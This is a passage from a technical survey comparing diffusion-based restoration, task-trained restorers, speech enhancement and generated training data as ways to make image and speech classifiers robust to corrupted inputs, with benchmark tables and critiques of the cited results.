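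But the guide cannot be the only problem, because DiffPure has no guide and does far worse on fog, at 1.6%. This is partly because added noise hardly hides smooth changes. At ᾱ = 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 relative to the image, on the scale from −1 to 1. On a single pixel, a brightness change of 0.1 is a fifth of this. Averaging over a block of 32 × 32 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.016 but leaves the brightness change at 0.1, more than six times as large. Enough noise to hide the fog would also hide most objects in the picture.

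Noise also does more harm to a low-contrast image, because the differences that identify the object are smaller. If low contrast reduces the two pixel values in the earlier example from ±1 to ±0.2, noising to ᾱ = 0.8 pushes the pixel across zero in 34.5% of cases instead of 2.3%. The reverse process then produces a sharp picture of the wrong object. This would explain why DiffPure does so badly on contrast and on fog, which also lowers contrast. DDA's guide limits this harm by preserving the foggy scene.

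Gao and colleagues suggest another cause. The diffusion model may treat a foggy picture as normal because some ImageNet photographs may already show fog or snow, and training may include alterations that look similar. If so, even a perfect model of the training images would not remove all fog.

DiffPure probably fails on noisy images, even though diffusion models are trained to remove noise, because its denoiser is set for less noise than the image contains. At step 150, the denoiser is set for noise with a standard deviation of about 0.52 relative to the image. If the corruption is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the same scale, the total after DiffPure adds its own noise is √(0.52² + 0.8²), or about 0.95. The denoiser removes roughly the amount it was trained to remove at that step and leaves much of the rest.

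Averaging mainly helps with weather. In Yu and colleagues' tests, using DDA's restored images alone lowered average accuracy on the four weather corruptions from 28.5% to 22.7%, and averaging raised it to 30.2%. In one example, DDA strengthened the frost on a picture of a salamander, and the classifier's answer changed to "spider web". Averaging lowered accuracy on noise by 1.3 points, because the original noisy image adds mostly errors.

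### Entropy and style guidance

Tsai, Chen and colleagues, in *GDA* (2024), replace the blurred copy with three other guides, none of which requires the restored image to match the input's brightness or colour. The first uses the classifier. At each reverse step, it makes k altered versions A_1, …, A_k of the estimated clean image and averages the predictions:

p̄(y) = (1/k) · Σ_i p( y | A_i(x̂_0) )

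The guide then reduces the entropy −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y). This entropy is low when the classifier confidently predicts the same class for every version, as it usually does for clean images. Tsai and colleagues found little benefit from using more than 16 versions.

The second guide adjusts style by using CLIP to make the image more similar to phrases such as "real photo". The third preserves content by comparing internal features of the diffusion model, so that each patch of the restored image stays closer to the same patch of the input than to other patches. Finally, GDA keeps the restored image only if the classifier's prediction for it has lower entropy than its prediction for the input.

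At severity 5, GDA scores 31.8% with ResNet-50, 42.2% with Swin-T and 44.8% with ConvNeXt-T, beating DDA by 2.1, 2.2 and 0.6 points. Removing the entropy guide lowers the scores to 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.4%, so the guide accounts for most of the gain over DDA with ResNet-50 but less of it with Swin-T.

The improvement on blur and weather is harder to judge. *GDA* reports results for these groups at severity 3, where restoration raises ResNet-50's accuracy on weather from 45.1% to 46.5%. For blur, accuracy is 30.5% without restoration, but one table gives 36.2% with GDA and another gives 32.4%. Only the lower figure is consistent with the published average. The same tables limit DDA to 10 reverse steps instead of its usual 50, so they understate the accuracy DDA can reach.

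Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the classifier already gives "spider web" the highest probability, changing the picture to lower the entropy may only produce a clearer spider web. The content guide should limit this, but it depends on features of a corrupted image. Tsai and colleagues also set the weights of the three guides separately for each benchmark. In practice, a user would have to choose the weights before knowing what the corruption is.

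### Training an editor on corrupted pairs

Oh and colleagues' method, Decorruptor, trains a diffusion model to recover clean ImageNet training photographs from copies altered in many ways. The alterations come from two existing techniques. PixMix mixes photographs with fractals and other complex patterns, and the other technique applies the varied distortions used to train a network called SimSiam.

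The starting point is Stable Diffusion, a model trained on a very large collection of web images. It works on a compressed representation z of the picture, which takes less memory and time than working on pixels. Training minimises

L = ‖ ε − ε_θ( z_t, t, c_T, c_I ) ‖²

where c_I is the corrupted image and c_T is the fixed instruction "Clean the image". In use, the reverse process starts from pure noise, and the network receives the corrupted image as an extra input at every step. There is no need to choose how much noise to add to the input, because Decorruptor does not add any to it. Instead, it follows the corrupted image closely in the early steps, which fix the layout, and less closely in the later ones, which add the detail.

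Oh and colleagues then trained a faster version by distillation. A consistency model learns to map any point on the reverse path directly to the path's end, so it needs 4 runs of the network instead of 20. With the time saved, they can restore the same input several times and average the predictions.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% | 49.4% |
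| Decorruptor, 20 steps | 30.5% | 37.8% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Distilled, 4 restorations | 32.8% | 39.7% | 44.0% | 48.6% |
| Distilled, 8 restorations | 34.2% | 41.1% | 45.2% | 49.8% |

These are again averages over ImageNet-C at severity 5. With a single restoration by the distilled model, ResNet-50's accuracy is 27.5%, so averaging four adds more than 5 points. This fits the theory that several plausible clean images are better than one. Since DDA uses one restoration, the comparison with it reflects the number of restorations as well as their quality. DDA might also improve with four restorations, but it would take four times as long.

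The gains on ImageNet-C̄ are much larger. With four restorations, accuracy rises from 25.8% to 47.1% for ResNet-50, from 44.2% to 55.8% for Swin-T and from 47.2% to 58.6% for ConvNeXt-T. DDA barely raised accuracy or slightly lowered it on the same images.

One explanation is that Decorruptor has learned a general skill of removing foreign patterns. Another is that its training images resemble the test images, since several corruptions in ImageNet-C̄ overlay a photograph with sparkles, waves or other patterns, and mixing photographs with fractals has a similar effect. Mintun and colleagues' findings on similar corruptions make the second explanation plausible, and both may be partly true. The choice of training alterations also matters. On ImageNet-C, Decorruptor scored 28.2% when trained with PixMix alone, 20.4% with the SimSiam distortions alone and 30.5% with both.

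Unlike DDA, Decorruptor therefore assumes that the corruption will be similar enough to something in its training pairs, although the exact corruption can be unknown in advance. Training the main model takes about two days on eight GPUs, and the distilled one takes another 24 GPU hours, whereas DDA can use an existing diffusion model without further training.

### Choosing among several samples

SteeringTTA, by Yu and colleagues, keeps DDA's guide but runs four reverse processes side by side. It starts from the classifier's most probable labels for the corrupted image, adding labels in order until their probabilities total at least 70%. Call this set C. Each of the four samples, known as particles, receives a reward based on its current estimate of the clean image:

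r = (1−α) · log Σ_{y in C} p(y | x̂_0) − α · H

where H is the entropy over the labels in C. The weight α rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Early on, the reward favours particles that still look like one of the plausible classes, and later it favours those that the classifier labels with confidence.

A particle's weight grows when its reward improves. Every five steps, the method checks whether a few particles have most of the weight, using

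effective number of particles = 1 / Σ_i g_i²

where g_i is particle i's share of the total weight. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is 1.9. Because this is below half of four, the method draws a new set of four from the old one, and particles with more weight are likely to appear more than once. At the end, it keeps the particle with the highest reward and averages its prediction with that for the original input, as DDA does.

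SteeringTTA avoids sending gradients from the classifier into the image, and it reached 31.6% accuracy. When Yu and colleagues used the same reward with gradients, accuracy was 31.0%, no better than DDA's 31.1%.

The gain of 0.5 points is only just larger than sampling error would be expected to produce. Yu and colleagues split their 500 photographs into five groups of 100 and tested each photograph under all 15 corruptions. SteeringTTA beat DDA in every group, by 0.93, 0.47, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.87 points. The mean difference is 0.51 points, with a standard error of about 0.17. With only five groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0 to 1.0. The gain amounts to about 38 more correct answers out of 7,500.

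Two other facts weaken the result. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, although both methods use random numbers. They also report four settings of SteeringTTA, with average accuracies of 30.6%, 30.9%, 31.3% and 31.6%, two of which are below DDA's. They say they fixed the settings in advance, but a small change in settings can erase the gain.

A more informative test gave the method the correct label and rewarded particles for matching it. The label is not available in real use, but the test shows how much could be gained from better selection. Accuracy rose to only 33.5%. It was about 7 points higher than DDA's on noise, but stayed at 18.2% on fog and 2.2% on contrast. Selection cannot help if all four samples still have fog, and the same guide steers the reverse process to keep the fog in all four.

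### Running times

The papers report the following times per image. Accuracy is for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and SteeringTTA's figure comes from the 500 photographs.

| Method | Seconds per image | Accuracy | Time reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 31.7 | 16.8% | Gao and colleagues |
| DDA | 13.5 | 29.7% | Gao and colleagues |
| DDA with a faster sampler | 2.4 | 27.0% | Gao and colleagues |
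| GDA | 3.5 | 31.8% | Tsai and colleagues |
| SteeringTTA | 13.2 | 31.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| DDA | 19.5 | 29.7% | Oh and colleagues |
| Decorruptor, 20 steps | 0.42 | 30.5% | Oh and colleagues |
| Distilled, 4 restorations | 0.14 | 32.8% | Oh and colleagues |
| Distilled, 8 restorations | 0.25 | 34.2% | Oh and colleagues |

Times from different papers are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues measured 13.5 seconds for DDA on an RTX 2080 Ti, while Oh and colleagues measured 19.5 seconds on an L40, a newer and more powerful GPU. The difference must come from the software or how each group measured the time. Tsai and colleagues list exactly the same times for DiffPure and DDA as Gao and colleagues, so they may have copied those times and measured only GDA themselves. The safest comparison is within Oh and colleagues' measurements, where the distilled model with four restorations is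 about 140 times as fast as DDA.

With the faster sampler, DEIS, DDA runs more than five times as fast and keeps 8.3 of its 11.0 points of improvement. GDA saves time by taking only 10 reverse steps, although its guides make each step slower. SteeringTTA is slower, taking 13.2 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 8.0 seconds for the version with gradients and a single sample.

These times also affect how well researchers can test the methods. The full severity 5 set has 750,000 images, so DDA, at 13.5 seconds each, would take about 117 days to restore them all on a single GPU. The distilled Decorruptor takes 0.14 seconds per image and would finish in a little over a day. That speed, about seven images a second, is enough for a camera that takes occasional photographs but too slow for ordinary video at 30 frames a second.

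## Restoring an input when the corruption is known

If the cause of the damage is known, one can write the corrupted input as

x̃ = A(x) + e

where A is the known part of the corruption, such as a blur of known width or a pattern of dead pixels, and e is random noise. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, this gives the corruption model that was missing before: κ(x̃ | x) is proportional to exp(−‖x̃ − A(x)‖² / 2τ²). The remaining problem is to draw clean images from p(x | x̃).

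### Diffusion posterior sampling

A diffusion model generates images by following its score ∇ log p(x_t), the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. The noise prediction supplies it, because the score is approximately −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1−ᾱ_t). Sampling from p(x | x̃) requires the score given x̃ instead. *Frequency-Guided Posterior Sampling for Diffusion-Based Image Restoration* (2024) splits it in two with Bayes' rule:

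∇ log p(x_t | x̃) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(x̃ | x_t)

The trained network gives the first term. The second measures how well x_t fits the corrupted input, and computing it exactly would mean averaging over every clean image that could have led to x_t. Diffusion posterior sampling, which *Enhancing Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems by Integrating Crafted Measurements* (2024) credits to Chung and colleagues in 2022, replaces all these images with their average x̂_0:

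∇ log p(x̃ | x_t) ≈ −(1/2τ²) · ∇ ‖ x̃ − A(x̂_0) ‖²

Starting from pure noise, the method repeats four steps:

1. Take one reverse step with the diffusion model, ignoring x̃.
2. Calculate x̂_0, the current estimate of the clean image.
3. Apply the known corruption to the estimate, which gives A(x̂_0).
4. Shift the result of step 1 so that A(x̂_0) moves closer to x̃.

Step 3 is the main difference from DDA, whose guide tends to put fog back into the picture. Diffusion posterior sampling adds the fog to the estimate before comparing it with the input, so a clear picture of the right scene matches the input best. But the method requires knowing A, which for realistic fog includes the thickness of the fog and the distance to every object.

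*Learning Diffusion Model from Noisy Measurement using Principled Expectation-Maximization Method* (2024) warns that the approximation is not guaranteed to reach the true p(x | x̃), even in simple cases. Suppose a clean pixel is −1 or +1, the corruption shrinks it to a fifth, τ is 0.1 and the measured value is 0.2. The clean value is almost certainly +1. If x_t is so noisy that both values are equally likely given x_t alone, x̂_0 is 0, and the method pushes the pixel towards +1 four times as hard as the exact formula would. Users therefore normally tune the strength of the push. Each step is also slower than in ordinary sampling, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion network.

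### Missing pixels

For missing pixels, A multiplies each pixel by a mask m, which is 1 where the pixel is visible and 0 where it is missing. The comparison in step 4 then covers only the visible pixels, and the diffusion model fills in the rest. *RePaint* (2022) does this without a gradient, by overwriting the visible part at every step:

x_{t−1} = m · (x̃ with noise added to level t−1) + (1 − m) · (reverse step from x_t)

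It also adds noise again and repeats some steps, which helps the filled area fit its surroundings. The same model can handle a mask of any shape.

A plausible filling may still change the classifier's answer. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Image Inpainting of Cell Distributions* (2023) tested this on 10,000 microscope images of brain tissue, with a classifier that names the brain region. The classifier gave the same answer after the repair in over 85% of cases, and its earlier answer was still among its top two in over 98%. Larger repairs changed the answer more often. These figures measure agreement with the classifier's earlier prediction, not accuracy. To know whether filling the hole helped, we also need the result with the hole left open.

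*Investigation of Neural Network Methods for Reconstruction and Classification of Texture Images* (2022) compared classification accuracy on photographs of rock with and without using a generative adversarial network to fill in missing parts. Overall accuracy was about 53% in both cases. The paper attributes the low accuracy to rock types with overlapping textures, and argues that the average hides useful effects on particular classes. Still, a repair can evidently look convincing without improving overall accuracy.

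### Restorers trained on pairs

The alternative is to train a network on pairs of clean and corrupted images, as Decorruptor does. This avoids having to write A as a formula but requires producing corrupted copies that resemble the real damage.

Liu, Vahdat and colleagues (2023), in *I²SB*, start the reverse process from the corrupted image instead of from pure noise, since the corrupted image already contains much of the scene. During training, they build intermediate images

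x_t = (b·x + a·x̃) / (a + b) + √( ab / (a + b) ) · ε

where a is the noise variance accumulated from the clean end and b the variance accumulated from the corrupted end. At the clean end a is 0 and x_t = x, while at the corrupted end b is 0 and x_t = x̃. The network learns to recover x from any point in between. On filling in, deblurring and JPEG repair, the method matched the image quality of diffusion methods that use A. It had learned the relevant part of A from the pairs.

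A restorer can fit its training pairs too closely. *RePaint* attributes the artefacts of rival methods to overfitting to the masks in their training data. Smaller mismatches between simulated and real corruption may matter less. For long-range face recognition, Guo and colleagues trained the same restorer on the same videos with two simulators of air turbulence. The correct person was among the top five matches for 37.75% of unrestored videos, 38.83% after training with the older simulator and 39.18% with the newer, more accurate one. The older simulator was enough for most of the small gain. The paper's introduction credits the newer simulator with a gain of 1.4 points over the older one at rank 20, but its table gives 0.3, and the 1.4 points are the gain over no restoration.

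### Identifying the corruption first

When several corruptions are possible, a system can first identify the type and then choose a restorer for it. Haque, Budnik and Yang (2022), in *CorrGAN*, train one generative adversarial network per corruption and a separate classifier to select it. Each restorer minimises

L = L_GAN + ‖ x̂ − x ‖ + ‖ h(x̂) − h(x) ‖

where x̂ is the restored image, L_GAN rewards realistic output and h(x) stands for values in the hidden layers of the object classifier. The last term penalises differences that matter to the classifier even when the pixel error is small.

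The method corrected up to 75.2% of the CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 had misclassified under fog or changed brightness. Haque and colleagues restored only images already known to be misclassified, so they did not measure how often restoration spoils a correct answer. If a classifier is 80% accurate, correcting 75% of its mistakes would gain 15 percentage points, but spoiling a tenth of its correct answers would lose 8. The selector's accuracy of 97.47% is similarly hard to interpret, because the selector only had to distinguish fog from changed brightness.

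A separate selector may be unnecessary. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Image Restoration Pre-training via Degradation Classification*, examined the internal features of four restoration networks trained on haze, rain and Gaussian noise. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier could use these features to tell five corruptions apart with 94 to 97% accuracy, although the networks had never been trained to remove two of them, motion blur and low light. With features from untrained networks, its accuracy was 52 to 71%. Training restoration networks to classify the corruption before training them to remove it raised PSNR by at least 2 decibels on average over five tasks. The study measured image quality, so it remains open how much this training would improve the accuracy of a classifier applied to the restored images.

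### Better-looking images and face recognition

Guo and colleagues test directly whether image quality matters for recognition. Their videos come from BRIAR, a US government research programme on recognising people at long range, where turbulent air blurs and distorts the picture. The test covers 424 people, with 675 others as distractors. In verification, the system decides whether two faces belong to the same person. The false-match rate is 0.1% according to the tables but 0.01% according to the description of the test. In rank-20 identification, the correct person must be among the 20 best matches. Missed identifications are enrolled people whom the system fails to name at a setting where it wrongly names 1% of strangers.

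| | No restoration | Restore every video | Skip clean videos | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 62.6% | 63.5% | 63.3% | 64.1% |
| Rank-20 identification | 87.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Missed identifications (lower is better) | 51.2% | 51.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

Restoring every video slightly improved verification and slightly worsened both kinds of identification. Training the restorer and recognizer together and skipping clean videos improved all three measures over no restoration, by 1.5, 0.2 and 1.3 points. The 0.2-point gain in rank-20 identification is best read as no change, because the tables give no margins of error and the gain would be less than one person if each of the 424 people counted once. It is also unclear how much skipping contributed to these gains, since the paper gives the same three figures in a comparison that varies only the training.

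In a further test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the restorer for recognition alone, which made the restored images much worse but barely changed recognition. PSNR fell from 31.9 to 15.7 decibels, equivalent to about 42 times the squared pixel error. Verification rose from 63.5 to 63.6% and rank-20 identification from 86.5 to 86.8%, while missed identifications rose from 51.6 to 52.5%.

Training on real degraded images helped far more than restoring the test images. In another experiment, with a different recognizer, adding low-quality BRIAR images to the training set raised rank-20 accuracy from 65.1% to 73.9%. Restoring the test images as well raised it only to 74.5%.

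### DiffAUD and restorers trained for a task

One can train a classifier to tolerate imperfect restorations. In *Diffusion-Based Adaptation for Classification of Unknown Degraded Images* (2024), Daultani, Tanaka and colleagues introduced DiffAUD, which adds this training to DDA. They trained one classifier on images corrupted with JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, and a second on images corrupted the same way and then restored by DDA. To classify a new input, DiffAUD gives the corrupted version to the first classifier and the restored version to the second, then adds their outputs.

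The accuracies below are averaged over all five severities of ImageNet-C, so they are higher than the severity 5 results given earlier for the same networks.

| Network | Ordinary classifier | Trained on known corruptions, no restoration | DDA | DiffAUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.5% | 47.3% | 46.6% | 52.1% |
| Swin-T | 53.6% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 57.5% | 61.3% | 59.4% | 64.3% |

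Training the classifier on three simple corruptions gave higher accuracy than DDA for every network, and the trained classifier needs no diffusion model when it is used. DiffAUD, which combines this training with diffusion, did better still. However, two of the training corruptions, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, are also in ImageNet-C, and the third, Gaussian blur, resembles its defocus blur. The four weather corruptions and contrast are therefore a fairer test of how the methods handle new corruptions. Averaged over these five, adding diffusion to the specially trained classifier raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 44.3% to 44.9% but lowers ConvNeXt-T's from 65.1% to 63.9%. ResNet-50 gains more on noise, blur and the other digital corruptions, but the gains are uneven. Its accuracy rises from 28.9% to 46.4% on glass blur but only from 50.1% to 50.8% on defocus blur.

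The diffusion step helps more on combined damage. Daultani and colleagues applied blur, noise and JPEG compression in sequence, as a camera might. ResNet-50 averaged 50.6% accuracy with the specially trained classifier, 57.5% with DDA and 65.0% with DiffAUD. The same three corruptions were used in training, so the test shows that DiffAUD can handle new combinations of them, but not whether it can handle new types.

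More recent work mostly trains the restorer for the task. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) traces this approach through SR4IR, a 2024 method that compares restored and clean images by the task network's features, and EDTR, which applied the idea to diffusion models in 2025. *UniRestore* (2025) notes that restorers built for recognition can produce less attractive pictures, and trains one model for both purposes with different prompts.

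Three methods from 2026 continue in this direction. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* replaces many random denoising steps with a single deterministic one and reaches 69.3% accuracy on degraded bird photographs, compared with EDTR's 67.2%. *TaskTok* divides an image into coded pieces and restores only those that matter for the task, and is reported to be more accurate than EDTR and 8.3 times as fast. *TaskIR* trains one restorer for eight corruptions with feedback from classification, segmentation and detection. All three results come from the methods' own developers. The shared finding that PSNR is a poor guide to accuracy is better supported, because it agrees with the BRIAR results and the theory.

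### Speech enhancement before recognition

Speech enhancement is the restoration of noisy recordings, and it shows even more clearly how the benefit depends on the recognizer. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, ran noisy recordings through five enhancers and compared several recognizers with 20 human listeners. Two of the enhancers are enough to show the pattern. NCSN++M predicts the clean speech directly, and SGMSE+ is a diffusion model. The table converts the published word accuracies to error rates.

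| Recognizer | Clean | Noisy | After NCSN++M | After SGMSE+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 28.8% | 40.3% |
| wav2vec2 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 18.9% | 31.5% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 22.1% |
| Parakeet | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 26.6% |
| Human listeners | 4.9% | 14.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% |

Enhancement reduces errors for QuartzNet, a small recognizer that makes many errors on noisy speech, but increases them for Whisper and Parakeet, which make few. The diffusion model's output scored highest of all five on an automatic quality measure, yet the people and every recognizer in the table made more errors on it than on any other enhanced version. The sample of 30 recordings is small, but several of these differences exceed 10 points.

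de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that Whisper and Parakeet saw plenty of noisy speech in training but little enhanced speech, so the enhancer replaces familiar noise with unfamiliar artefacts. They cite earlier work by Iwamoto and colleagues, which found artefacts more harmful than leftover noise and reduced the harm by mixing some of the noisy signal back in. DDA's averaging of two predictions probably helps for a similar reason.

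*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025), a company report on medical dictation, tested the enhancer MetricGAN+ with four speech recognizers on 500 mock consultations, with and without added noise. Enhancement raised the error rate in all 40 combinations, by 1.1 to 46.6 points, measured by a version of WER that ignores differences in how units and numbers are written. With loud background noise, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. On recordings without added noise, error rates rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points. But the report tested only one enhancer, which was trained to improve scores for how speech sounds to people.

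There may also be little accuracy to recover. *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026) reports a word error rate of 50.7% for Whisper on difficult clean recordings and 53.1% on noisy ones. Even perfect noise removal could lower the error rate by only 2.4 percentage points, and any artefacts introduced by imperfect removal can add errors.

Other enhancers do help. In *Robust Speech Recognition with Schrödinger Bridge-Based Speech Enhancement*, Nasretdinov, Korostik and Jukić (2025) used a generative model of the same type as I²SB on speech with noise and echo. It cut WER by about 40% relative to the unprocessed speech, which would turn a WER of 20% into 12%, and by about 8% relative to a direct predictor of similar size. Whether a generative enhancer helps therefore depends on the recordings, the enhancer and the recognizer together.

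Adapting a speech recognizer can remove the need for enhancement. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) studied speakers with dysarthria, a condition that impairs articulation. Enhancement improved the recognizer Whisper's word recognition before fine-tuning, but generally did not improve it further once Whisper had been fine-tuned on dysarthric speech.

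### An order for the choices

It makes sense to start with the corruption model, because a good simulator can supply A for posterior sampling, pairs of clean and corrupted images for training a restorer, or training images for the classifier. If simulated damage lowers accuracy much more or less than real damage does, the simulator needs to be improved before it is worth training a restorer.

The next choice is which inputs to restore. Suppose restoration raises accuracy by 10 points on damaged inputs and lowers it by 2 on clean ones. Restoring everything then raises overall accuracy only if more than one input in six is damaged. In *Attention-Based Preprocessing Framework for Improving Rare Transient Classification*, Sheng, Pham and colleagues (2025) search telescope images for rare stellar explosions. About 1.7% of the images were known to be faulty. They use a small network to flag the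 faulty images and leave the others alone. To avoid inventing detail, they reconstruct an image only if they can't find a good earlier exposure of the same patch of sky. In BRIAR, over 70% of the videos needed no restoration. Detectors used to choose which inputs to restore also make errors.

Candidate restorers should then be compared by the accuracy of the actual classifier on clean and damaged inputs in realistic proportions, with no restoration as one of the candidates. For speech, the measured accuracy also depends on the reference text. De Oliveira and colleagues found that scoring a recognizer against its own transcript of the clean recording, instead of the true text, raised its apparent accuracy by about 2 points.

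Fine-tuning the restorer and the classifier together comes last, since it needs labelled data and can damage a working restorer. Guo and colleagues minimise

L = L_recognition + λ · ‖ r₀(x̃) − r(x̃) ‖

where r is the restorer in training and r₀ a frozen copy of the original. The second term stops r from forgetting how to restore, and it needs no clean version of x̃, so real damaged videos can serve as training data. Updating only the last layers gave a validation accuracy of 73.5%, against 73.6% for updating all of them, so the cheaper option is a reasonable first attempt.

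## Training the classifier on generated data

A generative model can also help before the classifier goes into use, by supplying extra training images. The procedure is:

1. Train a generative model on clean images, or take an existing one.
2. Draw labelled images from it. Many models can generate a requested class, and for the others an ordinary classifier can label the samples.
3. Mix the generated images with real ones at a chosen ratio.
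4. Alter some of the images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours.
5. Train the classifier on the mixture.

If λ is the share of generated images, training minimises

L = (1 − λ) · (average loss on real images) + λ · (average loss on generated images)

Using generated data adds computation only during training. At test time, only the classifier runs, so it is as fast as one trained on real images alone, whereas DDA adds several seconds per image.

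### Why clean samples may not help

A model of clean images generates clean images, so the classifier's training data still contains no corruption. In the two-feature example, even with unlimited clean samples, the classifier would reach only 72.6% accuracy on the corrupted inputs, although 86.7% is possible.

Clean samples can still help if real images are scarce, because more varied content may improve the classifier in general. Altering the samples can help more. For example, a classifier trained with noise of standard deviation 1 added to feature 1 would reach 82.5% accuracy, even though the noise during use is twice as strong.

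Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, measured how training with generated images, without strong alterations, affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the generated images raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.8% and corrupted accuracy from 71.6% to 72.8%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 77.4% to 80.3% and corrupted accuracy from 48.1% to 51.1%. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy hardly changed on either dataset, so the generated images improved the classifiers overall without making them less sensitive to corruption.

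The gains were much larger on TinyImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. Clean accuracy rose from 62.0% to 73.4% and corrupted accuracy from 24.7% to 33.4%. But the generator for this dataset was trained on ImageNet itself, which has more photographs of these classes than TinyImageNet does, so part of the gain probably comes indirectly from those extra photographs.

### Stylized synthetic augmentation

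Siedel and colleagues combine generated images with style transfer, which gives an image the colours and textures of a painting but keeps the image's own shapes. The generated images, a million per dataset, come from a diffusion model called EDM, and the styles come from 1,000 paintings.

The style transfer uses a pretrained network to turn the picture and the painting into features, c and s. For each feature channel, it replaces the picture's mean μ and standard deviation σ with those of the painting:

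AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

A second network turns the mixture (1 − α)·c + α·AdaIN(c, s) back into a picture, where α sets the strength of the style. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in the photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the painting. A value of 2.5 is one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 7 at α = 1 and 4.75 at α = 0.5.

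Generated images often have slightly unrealistic textures. Siedel and colleagues expected random painted textures to stop the classifier from learning these flaws and make it rely on shape. They also used TrivialAugment, which alters each image in one randomly chosen way and at a random strength.

The best share of generated images was about 50% for the two CIFAR datasets and 60% for TinyImageNet. The number of images per training pass stayed the same, with a fresh random selection each time. Stylizing a larger share of the generated images than of the real ones generally worked best. Full-strength stylization worked best for real images, while a random strength between 0.1 and 1 for generated images gave a good balance between accuracy on clean and corrupted images.

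The ablation shows how much each part contributes:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.4% | 48.8% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
| Generated images | 80.3% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 33.7% |
| Style transfer | 78.9% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 39.4% |
| Generated images and style transfer | 81.3% | 63.7% | 73.1% | 39.2% |
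| Generated images and TrivialAugment | 82.3% | 67.1% | 73.7% | 45.6% |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.1% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 44.4% |
| All three | 82.4% | 71.6% | 73.1% | 48.0% |

Without a generative model, style transfer and TrivialAugment provide 94% of the total improvement on the corrupted images in CIFAR-100-C and 85% on those in TinyImageNet-C. Generated images add another 1.5 and 3.6 points, respectively.

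The table gives little evidence that style transfer is especially useful for generated images. Adding style transfer to TrivialAugment raises accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 4.2 points without generated images and by 4.5 points with them. On TinyImageNet-C, the gain is 5.0 points without them and only 2.4 with them. Part of the benefit may still come from replacing unrealistic textures in generated images, but style transfer also works well on real photographs.

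For their best results, Siedel and colleagues trained for 600 passes instead of 300. On the CIFAR datasets they also erased random patches and added noise of types absent from the test corruptions. NoisyMix, the strongest earlier method, combines AugMix with noise and the blending of different images. These are the accuracies on the 15 standard corruptions, with both methods trained for 600 passes:

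| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyMix | 92.8% | 72.8% | 41.3% |
| Stylized synthetic augmentation | 93.5% | 74.9% | 50.2% |

The paper's abstract gives 50.9% for TinyImageNet-C, but its results table gives 50.2%. Clean accuracy was also higher than with NoisyMix on all three datasets. The lead on CIFAR-10-C is too small to mean much, especially since the paper's comparisons use the best of three runs.

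The basic method's advantage on CIFAR disappears on the less familiar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues designed. After 300 passes, the basic method and the best rule-based combination both scored 86.1% on the CIFAR-10 version. On the CIFAR-100 version, the basic method scored 61.6% and the best rule-based combination scored 62.5%. The basic method still led clearly on the TinyImageNet version, with 44.7% against 40.4%.

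Adding Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-C and 2.7 points on TinyImageNet-C. Erasing patches and adding noise raised accuracy on both CIFAR datasets but slightly lowered it on TinyImageNet-C.

The method also worked with other networks. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet reached 62.0% accuracy on TinyImageNet-C, compared with 57.7% for a rule-based combination, with the same accuracy on clean images. Style transfer made each training pass about 2.7 times as long, similar to NoisyMix on TinyImageNet. All the experiments used small images, so it is unclear how large the gain would be on ImageNet-C.

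Developers usually choose a setting such as λ by comparing values on images held back from the training set, but here the generator had already trained on those images. Siedel and colleagues warn that this inflates the validation accuracy and favours too large a share of generated images. Holding back the validation images before training the generator avoids the problem.

### Replacing real images or adding to them

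Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested networks that had learned only from generated images. One was a ResNet-50 trained on about a million pictures from Stable Diffusion. The prompts named an ImageNet class, its broader category and a place. They compared it with a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs, using five corruptions from ImageNet-C and five from ImageNet-3DCC:

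| | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.1% | 42.9% |
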